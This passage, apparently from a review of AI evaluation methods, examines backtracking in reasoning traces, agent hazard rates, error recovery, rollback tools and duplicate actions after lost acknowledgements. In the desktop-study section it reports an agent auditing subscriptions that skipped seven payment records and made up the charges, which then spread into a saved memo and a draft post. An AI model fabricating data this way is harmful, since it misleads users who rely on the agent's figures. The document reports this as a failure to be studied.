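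The benchmark also can't show what "Wait" does to right answers, because every item contains an error. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tests both right and wrong answers, but only for one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model reconsidered 320,000 of its answers to MATH500 problems after a cue that began with "Wait". It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones, raising accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. It therefore corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and lost about 23% of the right ones. At these rates, revision would leave accuracy unchanged if about 50% of the initial answers were right.

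### Suppressing the words that signal doubt

Banning "Wait" might help show what backtracking contributes, if the word can trigger a correction. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) lowered the scores of "Wait" and certain other words so far that the model almost never chose them. They also tried a prompt meant to make the model skip its reasoning.

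| Model | Test | Normal | Words suppressed | Prompted to skip reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | 40.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | 34.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | 20.0% |

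Suppressing the words shortened these traces by 14% to 31% and barely changed accuracy. The models could still backtrack without the banned words, so this result does not show that backtracking is useless. In one example, Qwen3-32B still discarded an invalid root and checked its solution against both original equations.

A model may even recover from an error without writing a correction. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the traces of several models. On school arithmetic, models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases without correcting the error in the trace, and explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Counts of visible corrections would miss this kind of recovery, and banning words could not prevent it.

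A model can also write words like "wait" without changing its approach. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a distilled model, one trained to imitate a stronger model's traces. Inserting a single "wait" into its text made another "wait" about a hundred times more likely at each of the next 20 positions. Some of the apparent doubt in a long trace may therefore be repetition triggered by earlier words.

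Suppression hurts some models. Wang and colleagues found that distilled versions of Qwen3 lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on the harder AIME 2025. Ding and colleagues saw little loss in their distilled model, but they tested it on MATH500, which is easier. Perhaps distilled models need the suppressed words mainly on hard problems. The losses don't isolate the effect of backtracking, though, because Wang and colleagues also suppressed "now", "other" and "any", and a model that can't use such common words may write worse mathematics whether or not it backtracks.

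In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) discouraged reflection without restricting the model's vocabulary. They deleted the question from the model's input as soon as its trace reached an answer. On AIME 2024, this cut the remaining reasoning by 53%, and accuracy went from 63.3% to 66.7%, a difference of one problem. They propose that a model forms a quick guess from the question and keeps rechecking when its worked answer disagrees. Like Cheng and colleagues' mid-trace intervention, the experiment suggests that much of the reflection after a first answer is unnecessary, but it doesn't change the reasoning before that answer.

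### Training with and without search traces

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, instead controlled backtracking through training. They trained small models from scratch on Sudoku and on CountDown, a game in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. One model learned from complete searches, including dead ends, and the other only from correct solutions. They then tested both with equal amounts of computation. The model trained on searches wrote out one long search, while the other made many independent attempts and succeeded if any was right.

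The model without backtracking did better on CountDown and worse on Sudoku. One reason is that the backtracking model learned to imitate searches from a program that solved only 57% of the CountDown puzzles but about 98% of the Sudoku puzzles, which limited it much more on CountDown. Sudoku also requires a longer chain of choices, which seems to favour backtracking over starting again.

Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers rather than imitation, raised the CountDown backtracking model to nearly 70%, well above the program it had learned from. The other model became much better on its first attempt, but its attempts became more alike, so extra ones helped less.

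Qin and colleagues tested tiny models on games whose solutions are trivial to check. The model without backtracking would lose much of its advantage if nobody could tell which of its many attempts was right. The comparison is therefore partly between revising within one attempt and retrying independently with a perfect checker. An evaluation that allows only one of these may favour one kind of model.

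Training on backtracking can also improve answers that involve no visible revision. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on traces cut off after the first answer or after the sixth, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Final accuracy was 4.05 points higher with the longer traces, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. The small gap between first and final answers understates what reflection contributes to a model's ability, because some of the benefit comes during training.

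### Why backtracking can accompany both right and wrong answers

A few models reason without writing out their steps. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied one of these, Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state repeatedly through the same layers. Its designers trained it to produce an answer after any number of passes, so the researchers could see its current answer at each of 30 steps. They gave it 260 four-option questions and counted a backtrack whenever the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another for at least three.

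The model backtracked in 32% of cases, and its accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the rest. Cui and Ye conclude that it was more accurate because it revised. As with the exam records, the comparison can't establish this, because nobody assigned which cases would include backtracking, so the two groups may involve different questions.

Suppose backtracking has no effect on a model's accuracy. The model answers 100 questions on familiar topics, backtracks on 50 of them, and gets 60% right with or without backtracking. It also answers 100 questions on unfamiliar topics, backtracks on 10, and gets 20% right either way. Its accuracy is 32 out of 60, or 53%, on the questions where it backtracked and 48 out of 140, or 34%, on the others. The whole gap arises because familiar topics make up 50 of the 60 questions where it backtracked but only 50 of the other 140.

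The answers before and after each switch are better evidence. The model switched to the right answer in 52% of backtracks. But the study's breakdown of abandoned answers covers only wrong options, whose shares add up to 100%. Either the model never abandoned a right answer or the breakdown omits those cases, and the benefit of backtracking depends heavily on which is true. Cui and Ye could read the model's answer at every step, so they could settle this by reporting its accuracy on all the questions at each step.

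Written traces often show the opposite pattern. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had GPT-4o identify traces in which a model changed strategy partway through. Qwen2.5-1.5B was correct in 2.6% of traces with a shift and 16.4% of those without. Most of that difference also comes from the mix of problems. We calculate from their counts that about 83% of the shifts occurred in sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

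Comparing traces on the same problem removes this distortion. In mathematics, this adjustment reduced the accuracy gap from 18.4 points to 8.3. In crosswords, traces with shifts were 10.5 points more accurate before the adjustment and 3.3 points more accurate after it, and the smaller difference was not statistically significant. The remaining gap in mathematics doesn't prove that shifts do harm. A model may change strategy because its current attempt is already failing, and the shift may still improve its chances.

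The same caution applies to the timing of backtracking. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that early, isolated backtracking was often compatible with success, while late clusters tended to accompany wrong answers. But a model that is stuck would produce late clusters even if backtracking were harmless. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) comes closer to an experiment, finding that a trace's opening word could change its structure and accuracy on the same question. Backtracking lowered accuracy on factual questions but raised it on arithmetic under altered rules. A researcher could isolate its effect by saving a trace just before the model backtracks and continuing it many times, allowing the model to backtrack at that point in only half of the continuations.

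### What token limits and no-reasoning modes do to a score

Turning reasoning off can reduce a model's score on hard problems to nearly zero. Dang and colleagues made models answer immediately, took 64 such answers to each question and scored the most common one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.3% on AIME 2024 this way, compared with 76.7% when it reasoned. On a simple letter-counting task, it scored 55.8% instead of 99.2%. Most of the loss on AIME probably came from being unable to work through the problem at all, rather than from being unable to backtrack.

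Telling a model not to reason also doesn't necessarily prevent it from reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' test, QwQ-32B still wrote about 8,000 tokens per AIME problem when prompted to skip its reasoning, while Qwen3-32B, which has a trained no-reasoning mode, wrote fewer than 2,600. The two scores in that column of the table therefore describe different conditions. The runs with this prompt also had a limit of 10,000 tokens instead of 32,768, which may account for part of the loss.

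The effect of a token limit depends on the task and the model. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 2,241 tokens to reach its first answer on MATH500 and 11,823 on AIME 2025. An evaluator who found that an 8,000-token limit did little harm on MATH500 could apply the same limit to AIME 2025 and cut off a typical trace before it reached any answer.

The same limit can also distort a comparison between models. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-20b finished its reasoning after about 7,100 tokens on average, while Magistral Small took 14,272 to reach its first answer. When given enough tokens to finish, gpt-oss-20b scored 77.0% and Magistral Small scored 72.9%. A limit of 10,000 tokens would cut off a typical Magistral Small trace before its first answer without affecting a typical gpt-oss-20b trace, so the four-point gap could become much wider.

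Some traces that hit a token limit already contain the right answer. Ding and colleagues show a model solving a problem, then checking its solution repeatedly until it runs out of tokens without submitting an answer. When they suppressed words such as "wait", the share of failures they attributed to excessive reflection and truncation fell from 86% to 37%. Marking these traces wrong is fair in a test of reliability, because a user with the same token limit would get no answer either, but in a test of capability it counts a solved problem as unsolved.

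A score obtained without reasoning, or under a tight limit, is therefore a poor measure of what a model could do for someone willing to pay for longer traces. It is likely to underestimate the model most on the hardest tasks, where models need the most tokens before they have any answer to revise. The later section on dangerous capabilities covers how large a budget to allow.

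## Whether agents recover from mistakes during long tasks

A mistake in a reasoning trace only wastes tokens, but an agent's mistake can change the files and records that its later steps depend on. One mistake can therefore ruin a long task unless the agent notices and repairs it.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent has a 5% chance of a fatal slip at each one. It gets through without a slip 0.95^20, or 36%, of the time. If it notices and repairs half of its slips, only 2.5% of steps leave lasting damage, and it succeeds 60% of the time. For a slip rate q, a repair rate r and n steps,

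success = (1 − q(1 − r))^n.

Repair matters more in longer tasks. Over 100 steps, repairing half the slips raises success from 0.6% to 8%.

A success rate alone reveals little about whether an agent recovers from mistakes. In a 20-step task that fails if any error is left unrepaired, an agent that errs at 5% of steps and repairs half of its errors succeeds about 60% of the time. So does an agent that errs at 2.5% of steps and repairs nothing. An evaluation that prevented repairs would cut the first agent's success rate to 36% and leave the second's at 60%.

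### Constant and falling hazard

In survival analysis, the hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to data from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and timed people on the same tasks. He found that a constant hazard fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two.

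If the hazard is constant, each agent has a half-life, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. An agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, should be about a third of its half-life, or 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long.

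Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded at about half of tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded at more than 20% of 12-hour tasks.

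In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data using the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard changes. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

success = 0.5^((t/T)^k).

The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls over time when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every AI model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this result and gave up the constant-hazard model.

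| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

*Chance of success, calculated from the formula above. Each column assumes the same 50% horizon.*

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the 2025 model predicted, but worse on short ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 52 seconds, while a Weibull with a k of 0.6 gives about 3 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain, which is a problem because much useful work requires that level.

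### Whether falling hazard shows recovery

A falling hazard could mean that the agent gets better at catching its errors during a task, but a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if the agent never corrects a mistake.

Suppose half of the tasks in a test carry a 1% chance of failure at each step (the hazard) and the other half carry a 10% chance. The average hazard at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks but few of the easy ones, so the average among the surviving runs is 2.2%. After 40 steps it is 1.2%. The average has fallen by more than three-quarters, although the hazard within each task never changed. Ord made the same point in 2025 about pooling people of different abilities.

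METR's data can't show which explanation is right, because they record whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong. The short and long tasks on the curve are also different tasks, so a falling hazard here means only that success declines with task length more slowly than it would under a constant hazard.

Hamilton's estimates fit the mixed-difficulty explanation well. k stayed near 0.6 while the models improved greatly, as we would expect if it mainly reflected the spread of difficulty in METR's tasks. But k would also have stayed the same if models had made fewer errors without getting better at correcting them. The lower k for humans is weak evidence that people recover better, since the human data mix people of different abilities as well as tasks of different difficulty.

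A constant hazard wouldn't have shown that agents fail to recover, either, because the agent in the opening example repairs half its slips and still has a constant hazard of 2.5% per step. To learn about recovery, researchers have to look at what happens within a task after a mistake.

### How errors in the context affect later steps

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task simple enough to score at every turn. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it got a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven small and medium-sized models in this test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

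The researchers marked a turn correct if the model changed the total by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. An old mistake therefore didn't automatically count against later turns, but accuracy still fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, so context length alone did them little harm. Adding errors to the history lowered their accuracy, as it did for smaller models, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models' tendency to continue patterns in their context, including patterns of mistakes.

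Reasoning stopped earlier mistakes from making Qwen3 models less accurate. With reasoning switched on, the models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software deletes earlier reasoning traces, which lets the model approach each turn afresh. Asking non-reasoning models to write out their steps did not remove the effect of earlier mistakes.

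Telling Gemma 3 models to check the previous total before continuing helped in early turns, but the extra text filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved with the same instruction, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking.

Sinha and colleagues got better results by trimming the history. When they showed Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns, it kept an accurate total for longer, and shorter histories helped more. Trimming suits a running total because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. In other tasks, it could remove an early instruction that the agent still needs.

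The experiment shows that reasoning can stop old errors from causing new ones, but not that it leads models to correct the old ones. A model that adds the right number to a wrong total gets credit for the turn, although the total stays wrong. The scoring would penalise a model for restoring the correct total, because the change from the previous turn would be the wrong size.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested whether a small model, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, would recover from a counting error. The model processed a series of records and began each reply with a count of the records so far. In 20 undisturbed runs of 400 steps, it never miscounted. In another 20 runs, Serval raised one count by ten partway through. The model continued from the wrong number in every run, and the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When each later message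 included the last correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

These experiments used simple tasks, and the models that showed self-conditioning did not reason between turns, as most agents now do. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning. That estimate is rough, since an agent may repeat a mistake because the task is too hard, rather than because the earlier mistake is in its context.

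Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, raises the hazard (the chance of failing at the next step) as a task goes on. In METR's data, however, the hazard falls when measured across tasks. Both can be true, because combining easy and hard tasks can hide a rise within each task.

### Starting agents in a faulty state

The most direct test of recovery is to give an agent a task that has already gone wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with agents that operate a desktop computer.

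1. Six agents attempted 184 tasks three times each on a simulated desktop with up to 17 applications, including email, banking and a calendar.
2. If an agent failed a task all three times, the researchers kept its best attempt. Annotators then found the earliest damaging action that the agent had not undone.
3. The researchers repaired any unrelated slips before that action, so that only one original error remained.
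4. They replayed the attempt up to the error, or up to 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps past it.
5. The agent took over with the recorded steps presented as its own history and had one chance to finish the task.

In one failed attempt, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven payment records at step 14 and made up the charges. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in a saved memo and a draft post. Editing the post would not fix the memo or recover the true charges.

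The procedure produced 2,250 faulty states from 619 failed attempts. The table shows the three strongest agents. The other three each recovered from at most 4.6% of their faulty states.

| Agent | Success from a clean start | Recognised an earlier error unaided | Recovered unaided | Recovered when told there was an error | Recovered when told where it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 37.7% | 21.7% (15 of 69) | 27.5% | 42.0% |
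| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 33.1% | 23.7% (33 of 139) | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 30.9% | 12.0% (21 of 175) | 18.3% | 31.4% |

The 85.0% figure covers all 184 tasks, while the 21.7% figure covers only the 27 that GPT 5.5 had failed three times. In the runs used to select those 27 tasks, it never succeeded from a clean start. The drop between the two figures therefore doesn't measure how much harm one error does. To measure that, the researchers would need to run GPT 5.5 again from a clean start on the same 27 tasks, or from a faulty start on tasks it usually completes.

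The faulty states also exclude every mistake that an agent had already corrected on its own, so these agents probably correct a larger share of all their mistakes than the table shows.

Selection also distorts the comparison between agents. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 51 tasks three times, compared with 27 for GPT 5.5, so the errors left for GPT 5.5 were probably harder, as Hu and colleagues point out. GPT 5.5's slightly lower recovery rate is therefore not evidence that it recovers less well. The same problem affects the earlier comparison of how often strong and weak models correct their wrong answers.

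GPT 5.5's failures were concentrated in a small share of tasks. A score of 85.0% over 552 runs leaves about 83 failures. If the score comes from the same three runs per task, 81 of those failures came from 27 tasks that it failed all three times. If every run had the same 15% risk of failure, we would expect fewer than one such task. This benchmark is not METR's, but it shows that task difficulty can vary enough to plausibly explain a falling hazard.

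The effect of hints is more informative, because each agent faced the same states with and without them. Telling the three strongest agents that there was an error raised recovery by about 6 points, while telling them the error's step, application and type raised it by 17 to 20 points. Finding the error was a major obstacle, but even when told where it was, these agents failed to recover from more than half of the states.

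Agents noticed slips, such as misclicks and typing errors, more easily than planning errors, such as working from made-up data or covering the wrong period. Across all six agents, 33 of the 48 unaided recoveries at the point of the original error were from slips, and none were from planning errors. Telling agents where the error was, and not just that there was one, led to 23 more recoveries, 19 of them from planning errors.

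When an error had spread to other applications, unaided agents returned to the application where it began in only 33% of runs. In the rest they worked on the visible symptoms, and none of those runs succeeded. When agents were told where the error began, they returned there in 93% of runs, but only about one in ten of those runs recovered. These figures mostly describe the three weaker agents, which supplied 83% of the states.

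Agents also recovered less often as more steps passed after the error. None of the 180 attempts that began 25 steps after the error succeeded. By then the agents could no longer see the error, because they had access only to their latest 20 screenshots. However, only 19 of those 180 attempts involved the three strongest agents, which had recovered in 3 of the 30 attempts that began 20 steps after the error. If their true recovery rate had stayed at 10%, they would still have failed all 19 about one time in seven.

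Training can improve success from a clean start without improving recovery. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B on successful runs, which raised its clean-start score from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. Training on successful recoveries instead raised the clean-start score to 24.5% and the recovery rate to 10.3%.

The recovery-trained model then took over the 175 states from Kimi-K3's failures and recovered from 26, while Kimi-K3 recovered from 21. The comparison is biased against Kimi-K3 because it had already failed these tasks three times, and a difference of five could be chance. Still, the recovery-trained model matched Kimi-K3 at recovery despite scoring 24.5% from a clean start, compared with Kimi-K3's 66.9%.

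### Giving agents a rollback tool

The agents in that study had to repair the damage without returning to an earlier point. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do better if they can go back.

The study used 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program described the first unmet requirement. A run ended when the agent met every requirement or failed the same one five times in a row. Agents received this external feedback under every strategy.

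An agent with the rollback tool could choose an earlier point in its run. The software then restored the files in the agent's working folder and cut the agent's conversation back to that point. The agent also wrote a note about what had gone wrong and could still read it after the rollback.

| Strategy after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
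| Start again with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Allow a return to a chosen earlier point, with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% |

*Share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.*

Rollback raised GPT-5.4's success rate by 25.6 points compared with continuing from the damaged state. Starting again with notes raised it by 15.8 points, which means that much of rollback's benefit came from leaving the damaged state. For the smaller model, rollback's advantage over starting again was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

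One task shows why returning to a chosen point can help. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical image files and catalogue a set of files, six of them deliberately malformed. It repaired the library but ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. When it could only continue, it made new malformed files that didn't match the originals. When it had to start again, it recovered the originals each time but lost its repairs, and it failed all 26 new attempts. With rollback, it returned to the moment before cataloguing, kept its repairs and completed the task.

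Most of the gain depended on using all the parts of rollback together. When the software rolled back GPT-5.4's conversation but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the 62.2% for continuing without rollback. The agent then had to work with changes it no longer had a record of making. Without the notes, success was 51.2%, perhaps because the agent repeated failed approaches. When the software restored the files but not the conversation, success was 65.9%, slightly better than continuing.

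The gain from rollback was also much smaller on an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%, or four more tasks out of 89. Starting again with notes lowered success to 70.8%. Zhuang and colleagues had written their own tasks so that meeting one requirement could make a later one harder or impossible, which creates more opportunities for rollback to help.

They also took 50 runs in which GPT-5.4 had got stuck and resumed each from identical copies, with and without rollback. The model completed 15 runs with rollback and 4 without. Because continuing had already failed in all 50 runs, this is better evidence of how much rollback helps a stuck agent than of its average benefit.

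The study set no limit on time or tokens and reports the length of runs in model and tool calls, so the cost in money is unclear. The agent with rollback kept completing tasks after the others had levelled off, but this was partly because repeated failures ended the others' runs. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra attempts.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested rollback in which the model reviews its own progress instead of relying on a checker that lists unmet requirements. The review happens when the agent requests help or after four to eight steps. If the model judges that the attempt is failing, it picks an earlier point to return to.

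During a rollback, the software restores the environment and the conversation but keeps a separate memory of the goal, facts about the environment, progress from earlier attempts and the reason the last attempt failed. This memory leaves out the agent's current situation, such as which objects it is carrying, because a rollback can make that information false.

The researchers separated the effects of rollback and memory on 271 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments.

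| Model | Neither | Memory only | Rollback only | Both | Steps per task, memory only → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 36.7% | 43.1 → 51.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.9% | 70.5% | 69.4% | 76.8% | 36.5 → 42.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 79.7% | 31.7 → 39.2 |

*Share of tasks completed. The versions with memory or rollback also include the reviewer.*

Adding rollback to memory raised success by 2.7 to 6.3 points. It also increased the number of steps by 16% to 24% and added one or two model calls per task to the 8 to 11 that the reviewer and memory already needed. These gains are much smaller than the 25.6 points GPT-5.4 gained in the engineering tasks, but the tasks, models and feedback all differ. An agent has a much clearer reason to go back when a program identifies an unmet requirement than when the agent only suspects a mistake.

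Rollback can also reduce performance. GA-Rollback, an earlier method that checks for mistakes at regular intervals, lowered DeepSeek-V3's average success over three benchmarks from 62.9% to 47.7%. It rolled back about three times per ScienceWorld task, compared with about once for the new method. Qwen3.8-27B completed 75.6% of ScienceWorld tasks with memory alone, but only 71.6% when every rollback sent it back to the start. If an agent doesn't improve when given a rollback tool, the tool may be poor, and the agent might still benefit from a better one.

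### Matching the test to the conditions of use

Success rates on tasks that start without errors overstate an agent's reliability when its real work often contains earlier mistakes. An agent may inherit these mistakes from a colleague, another agent or its own earlier session. Suppose it completes 85% of error-free tasks but only 50% of tasks with an inherited error. If a fifth of its tasks contain such errors, its overall success rate is 78%.

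A clean-start score also overstates reliability when real tasks are longer than the test. An agent that succeeds 85% of the time on the test would succeed 52% of the time on tasks four times as long if the hazard is constant, but 69% of the time if the hazard falls over time with a k of 0.6. Uncertainty about the hazard could therefore affect the decision to use the agent, even before accounting for self-conditioning or inherited errors.

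Errors that produce no warning are especially easy to underestimate. In the desktop study, 60% of the perception, planning and termination errors became apparent only at the final step. A user who expects to step in when something looks wrong may not get the chance, and a short test may end before the damage appears.

An evaluation that doesn't allow rollback understates an agent's capability if the person using the agent would have rollback. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code, and someone working in a virtual machine can save its state before each risky step. In the engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 failed 38% of the time without rollback and 12% with it. An evaluation without rollback would therefore have made about a quarter of the tasks look beyond the model's ability.

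The size of the understatement also depends on whether the user can tell that an attempt has failed. Someone with a good set of tests could expect gains closer to those in the engineering tasks, while someone relying on the agent's own judgement might gain only a few points, or see a loss if the tool is poor. Both rollback systems restore only the environment they control, so a test of an agent that writes code in a private copy and then installs it on a live system should allow rollback until installation, but not after.

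## Retries and errors that cannot be undone

A rollback tool can always rewind an agent's context, which is only data, but it can't take back a payment. Retrying may also repeat a payment that has already gone through.

### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort an agent's actions by how far anyone can reverse them.

| Class | What going back requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a file |
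| Exactly undoable | An inverse action that restores the earlier state | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | A further action that makes the result acceptable, at some cost | Booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or only a prohibitively expensive one | Deleting the only copy of some data |

They call actions that have no effect "idempotent". Engineers usually use that word more broadly, for any action that has the same result whether it happens once or several times. Switching a setting on is idempotent in this sense, although it does have an effect. The broader sense matters more for retries, since repeating such an action does no harm.

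Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. Someone can restore a deleted database from a current backup stored elsewhere, but not if the only backup was deleted too. This makes it risky to judge a task by its list of tools, as Zhai and colleagues do when they calculate the share of tools whose actions have no effect or can be exactly undone. Their measure also leaves out how often an agent uses each tool, so an agent with nine harmless tools and one that sends money scores 90% even if it sends money at every other step.

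One possible safeguard is to block any action that software can't find a way to undo. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested this with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. Blocking raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain, but it often lowered the scores of the stronger models. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.660 to 0.541 on airline tasks and from 0.383 to 0.173 on retail tasks. Some tasks presumably require an action that can't be undone. The score also doesn't count avoided harm, so these results don't show whether blocking was worthwhile overall.

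### When a payment goes through but the agent sees an error

Suppose an agent renews a customer's subscription. The payment service charges the customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees a timeout. Engineers call this a lost acknowledgement. If the agent retries, the customer pays twice. But the agent would have seen the same timeout if the payment had failed, and then giving up would leave the customer without a subscription.

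*UndoBench* tests how well agents recover from a lost acknowledgement. It contains 36 workflows in eight business areas, including payments, messaging and databases, and the main study uses 12 that the researchers held back during development. Each workflow runs twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a lost acknowledgement. The recovery rate counts only pairs in which the normal run succeeded, so it doesn't treat an agent's inability to do the task as a failure to recover.

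The main study tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 2,880 pairs of runs, each with one normal run and one with a fault. The models succeeded in 2,406 of the normal runs (83.5%). In 1,124 of those 2,406 pairs (46.7%), they also succeeded with the fault. A third of the pairs used naive retry, in which the harness repeats a call up to three times if it returns an error. Naive retry produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 512 of 960 trials (53.3%).

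These averages combine workflows with very different results. Under naive retry, the agents always recovered on three workflows and never on five. Nothing in those five prevented a repeated request from taking effect, and all 400 of their trials produced a duplicate. On a workflow that labels a software release, a repeated request did no harm because the system rejects a second label with the same name. The overall recovery rate therefore depends heavily on how many unprotected services the researchers included.

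They later ran the same 12 workflows with two commercial models.

| Model | Success without a fault | Recovery with naive retry | Duplicates with naive retry | Recovery with idempotency keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small Llama models | 83.5% | 42.8% | 53.3% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 65.6% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 21.9% | 51.3% | 33.1% |

*Idempotency keys, explained below, let a server ignore a repeated request. Only some of the services honoured them.*

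The commercial models recovered less often than the small ones, so general ability seems to have mattered little. The harness repeated failed calls automatically, so the model had few chances to prevent a duplicate. Gemini's 21% recovery rate, quoted in the first section, comes from this condition and probably reflects the harness at least as much as the model.

### Leaving the retry to the model

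Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, let models decide whether to retry. Li tested nine models on LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and software deployment. The six strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes where the acknowledgement was lost, because they usually checked whether the first attempt had gone through before trying again.

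Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of them, produced duplicates in 14% of episodes across lost acknowledgements and two similar faults, compared with 65.6% under UndoBench's naive retry. The tasks differ, and LIMBO's instructions included a request that every action happen exactly once. Removing that request raised the duplicate rate on these faults from 4% to 7% for strong models and from 29% to 51% for weaker ones.

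In another test on LIMBO, the harness automatically retried failed calls. The share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, and half of all episodes produced a duplicate. An evaluator who leaves automatic retries on may blame the model for double charges it could not have prevented.

An agent can avoid every duplicate by never retrying, so a fair test also needs cases where the request failed. LIMBO includes these, with the same error message as when the request succeeded, and agents completed the task in 99% of them. In UndoBench's lost-acknowledgement runs, the action has always gone through, so agents can't lose points for not retrying. One method tested there checks before retrying and doesn't retry if it can't check. On seven workflows it couldn't check, so it did nothing and scored 100%.

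### When checking first is not enough

Checking works only if the action's effect is already visible. In another LIMBO fault, the request is still in transit when the agent stops waiting. The agent looks up the customer's charges, finds none and charges again, and then the original charge arrives. The strong models that almost never duplicated an action after a lost acknowledgement did so in 56% of these episodes. The rate was 74% when the network delivered a single request twice. In that case the agent sees an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check.

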